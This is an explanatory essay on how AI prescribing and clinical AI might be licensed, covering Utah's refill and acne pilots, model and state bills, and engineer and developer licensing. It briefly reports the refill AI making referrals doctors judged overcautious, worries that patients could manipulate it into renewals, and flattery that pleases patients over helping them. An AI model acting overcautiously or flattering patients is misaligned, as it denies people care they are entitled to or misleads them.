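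TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the results the state published from the first five months. The AI system proposed a renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those proposals. It referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

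| Out of 100 requests | Doctor was satisfied with a renewal | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the referral |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed a renewal | About 66 | About 6 |
| AI referred the case | About 9 | About 19 |

By this count, the doctors thought about 26 requests in 100 needed more attention, and the AI system identified roughly three quarters of them. Without the review, the system would have sent the other six or so to a pharmacy. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, since the doctors often just wanted a confirming lab result.

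The agreement rate has several weaknesses as evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The reviewers also judged each renewal from information the AI system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would let the system and its reviewers catch such omissions.

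Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. The later 91 percent was for a different task, so the earlier figure could still be right, but the gap shows that a company's own test on one task can be a poor guide to agreement on another.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement was a controlled test and that a doctor still reviewed every refill. The department let the pilot continue but later dropped two drugs from the list.

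Other critics worry about what happens when doctors stop reviewing every case. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes concerns that people with addictions could manipulate the system into renewing drugs, or that it could miss warning signs that a doctor would notice. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford wrote that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a mistake injures someone. Bressman objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, deploy first and promise to study the results later. He compares this with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how uneven medical schools were and led to common standards.

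Utah has moved slowly with the refill pilot. In October 2026, doctors still had to approve every renewal (Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026), although the agreement was only for 12 months. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

That month it announced three more pilots, one of which lets an app by Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 percent each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor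 chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

To advance a stage, Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a reason to stop a prescription, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The agreement rule is fairly strict. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, an app with a true agreement rate of 90 percent would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The rule against misses is weaker than it sounds, because few acne patients may have such a reason. If ten of them did and the app caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

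The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the new agreements only suspend some state enforcement. Patients can still sue, and the professional standard of care stays the same.

### A model law for state licenses

Utah's agreements are temporary exceptions to its laws. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would let states license AI providers permanently. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state legislators, publishes its own version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

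The bill would give the license to a company, not a model. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from providing information to treating patients without supervision, somewhat like the levels supervisors use for medical residents. It also sorts conditions by urgency. A company would start with a two-year provisional license under state supervision, carry insurance equivalent to a doctor's, and report harmful events. The state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days.

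The Cicero Institute, a policy think tank, argues that delaying AI would also harm patients, who already suffer from long waits and hospital closures. A regulator that ignored this harm could reject systems that would save lives. But the bill would presume that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk, whereas medical licensing bars people from practicing until they have shown competence. The bill would also limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the state would know least about how safe the system was.

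### New York's bill on unlicensed chatbots

New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, is modeled on the rule against unlicensed practice. It would make a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The bill covers several professions, including medicine and law. An injured user could sue for damages, and the owner couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026, but it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

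The bill would close a gap, because a company can currently offer something close to professional advice without passing any professional tests. However, a person can go to medical school and get a license, while the bill gives a chatbot's owner no way to get the chatbot licensed. A cautious company would have to make its chatbot refuse many questions. Its users might lose useful information as well as bad advice, since it is hard to say where general information about a drug becomes medical advice. Laws like Utah's and New York's could work together, with the first licensing good systems and the second penalizing companies that skip the license.

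### Licensing the product, the engineer or the developer

Others think it is a mistake to license AI as a practitioner. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration tells the aviation industry to treat AI as a tool and avoid personifying it. People who think of software as a copilot may hold it responsible for decisions, when the responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. The agency would certify AI systems on engineering evidence, as it does engines. It also distinguishes systems that have finished training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to certify.

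Product certification doesn't require assuming that a machine thinks like a person. It works best when engineers can list what the product should do, which is very hard to do for general-purpose models. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI model as a medical device.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the engineers who design AI systems. As a profession, they would control how companies design these systems, and their duty to the public would come before their employer's profits. The license would go to people, who can fear losing it and who resemble their examiners. An engineer who refused to release an unsafe model could also cite the profession's rules. But good engineers can't guarantee a good model if they can't predict its behavior. Hundreds of engineers may also work on one system, which makes it hard to decide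 whose license to revoke.

A regulator could also focus on the company that develops the AI. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI systems and would have given certified developers a legal defense in some injury lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits of developers. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. An audit can reveal that a company skipped its safety tests, which no examination of the finished model would show. But private certifiers that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient, so the reliability of their certifications would depend largely on who chooses and pays them.

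### What the schemes leave out

| Scheme | Examination | Supervision | Scope | Monitoring | Sanction | Evidence about the AI's motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues | Tests and proofs | Human control at first, if needed | Missions and conditions | During use, with retesting | Recall or a narrower license | None |
| Bressman and colleagues | Tests of each competency | Pilot in accredited centers | Functions, patients and autonomy | Annual tests and clinical results | Probation, suspension or revocation | None |
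| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Medical licensing exams | Reviewed cases in a clinic | Set tasks in one setting | Continuous | Loss of the license | None |
| Utah's pilots | No common exam | Doctors' review, reduced in stages | Listed drugs or treatments | Reports and sampled cases | Return to full review or normal enforcement | None |
| Cicero Institute | Evidence of competence | Two-year provisional license | Urgency and autonomy | Reports of harmful events | Suspension or revocation | None |
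| New York's S7263 | None | None | No licensed work | None | Damages | None |
| Product certification | Engineering tests | The user stays responsible | Approved uses | Reports of defects | Withdrawal of approval | None |
| Sharma | For engineers | For engineers | Engineering work | By the profession | Loss of the engineer's license | None |
| Developer audits | Varies | None | None | Outside audits | Loss of legal protection, if any | None |

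Human licensing has at least weak evidence for the last column, such as criminal records, references and supervisors' opinions of a trainee's integrity. Bressman and colleagues compare doctors with AI systems but omit these checks even for the doctors. The tests for flattery that Bressman wants come closest to providing such evidence for AI, because a system that mainly tries to please patients will sometimes give different advice from one that tries to help them. But two systems could pass such a test for different reasons. The Cicero Institute's bill would impose a duty of loyalty and forbid a company to steer patients toward treatments for profit. This rule governs conduct and gives an examiner no way to find out what a model is aiming at.

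The omission matters little for Nolla's app, which can prescribe only a few creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would matter much more at the highest level in the Cicero Institute's bill, where an AI system could treat a critically ill patient without clinician review.
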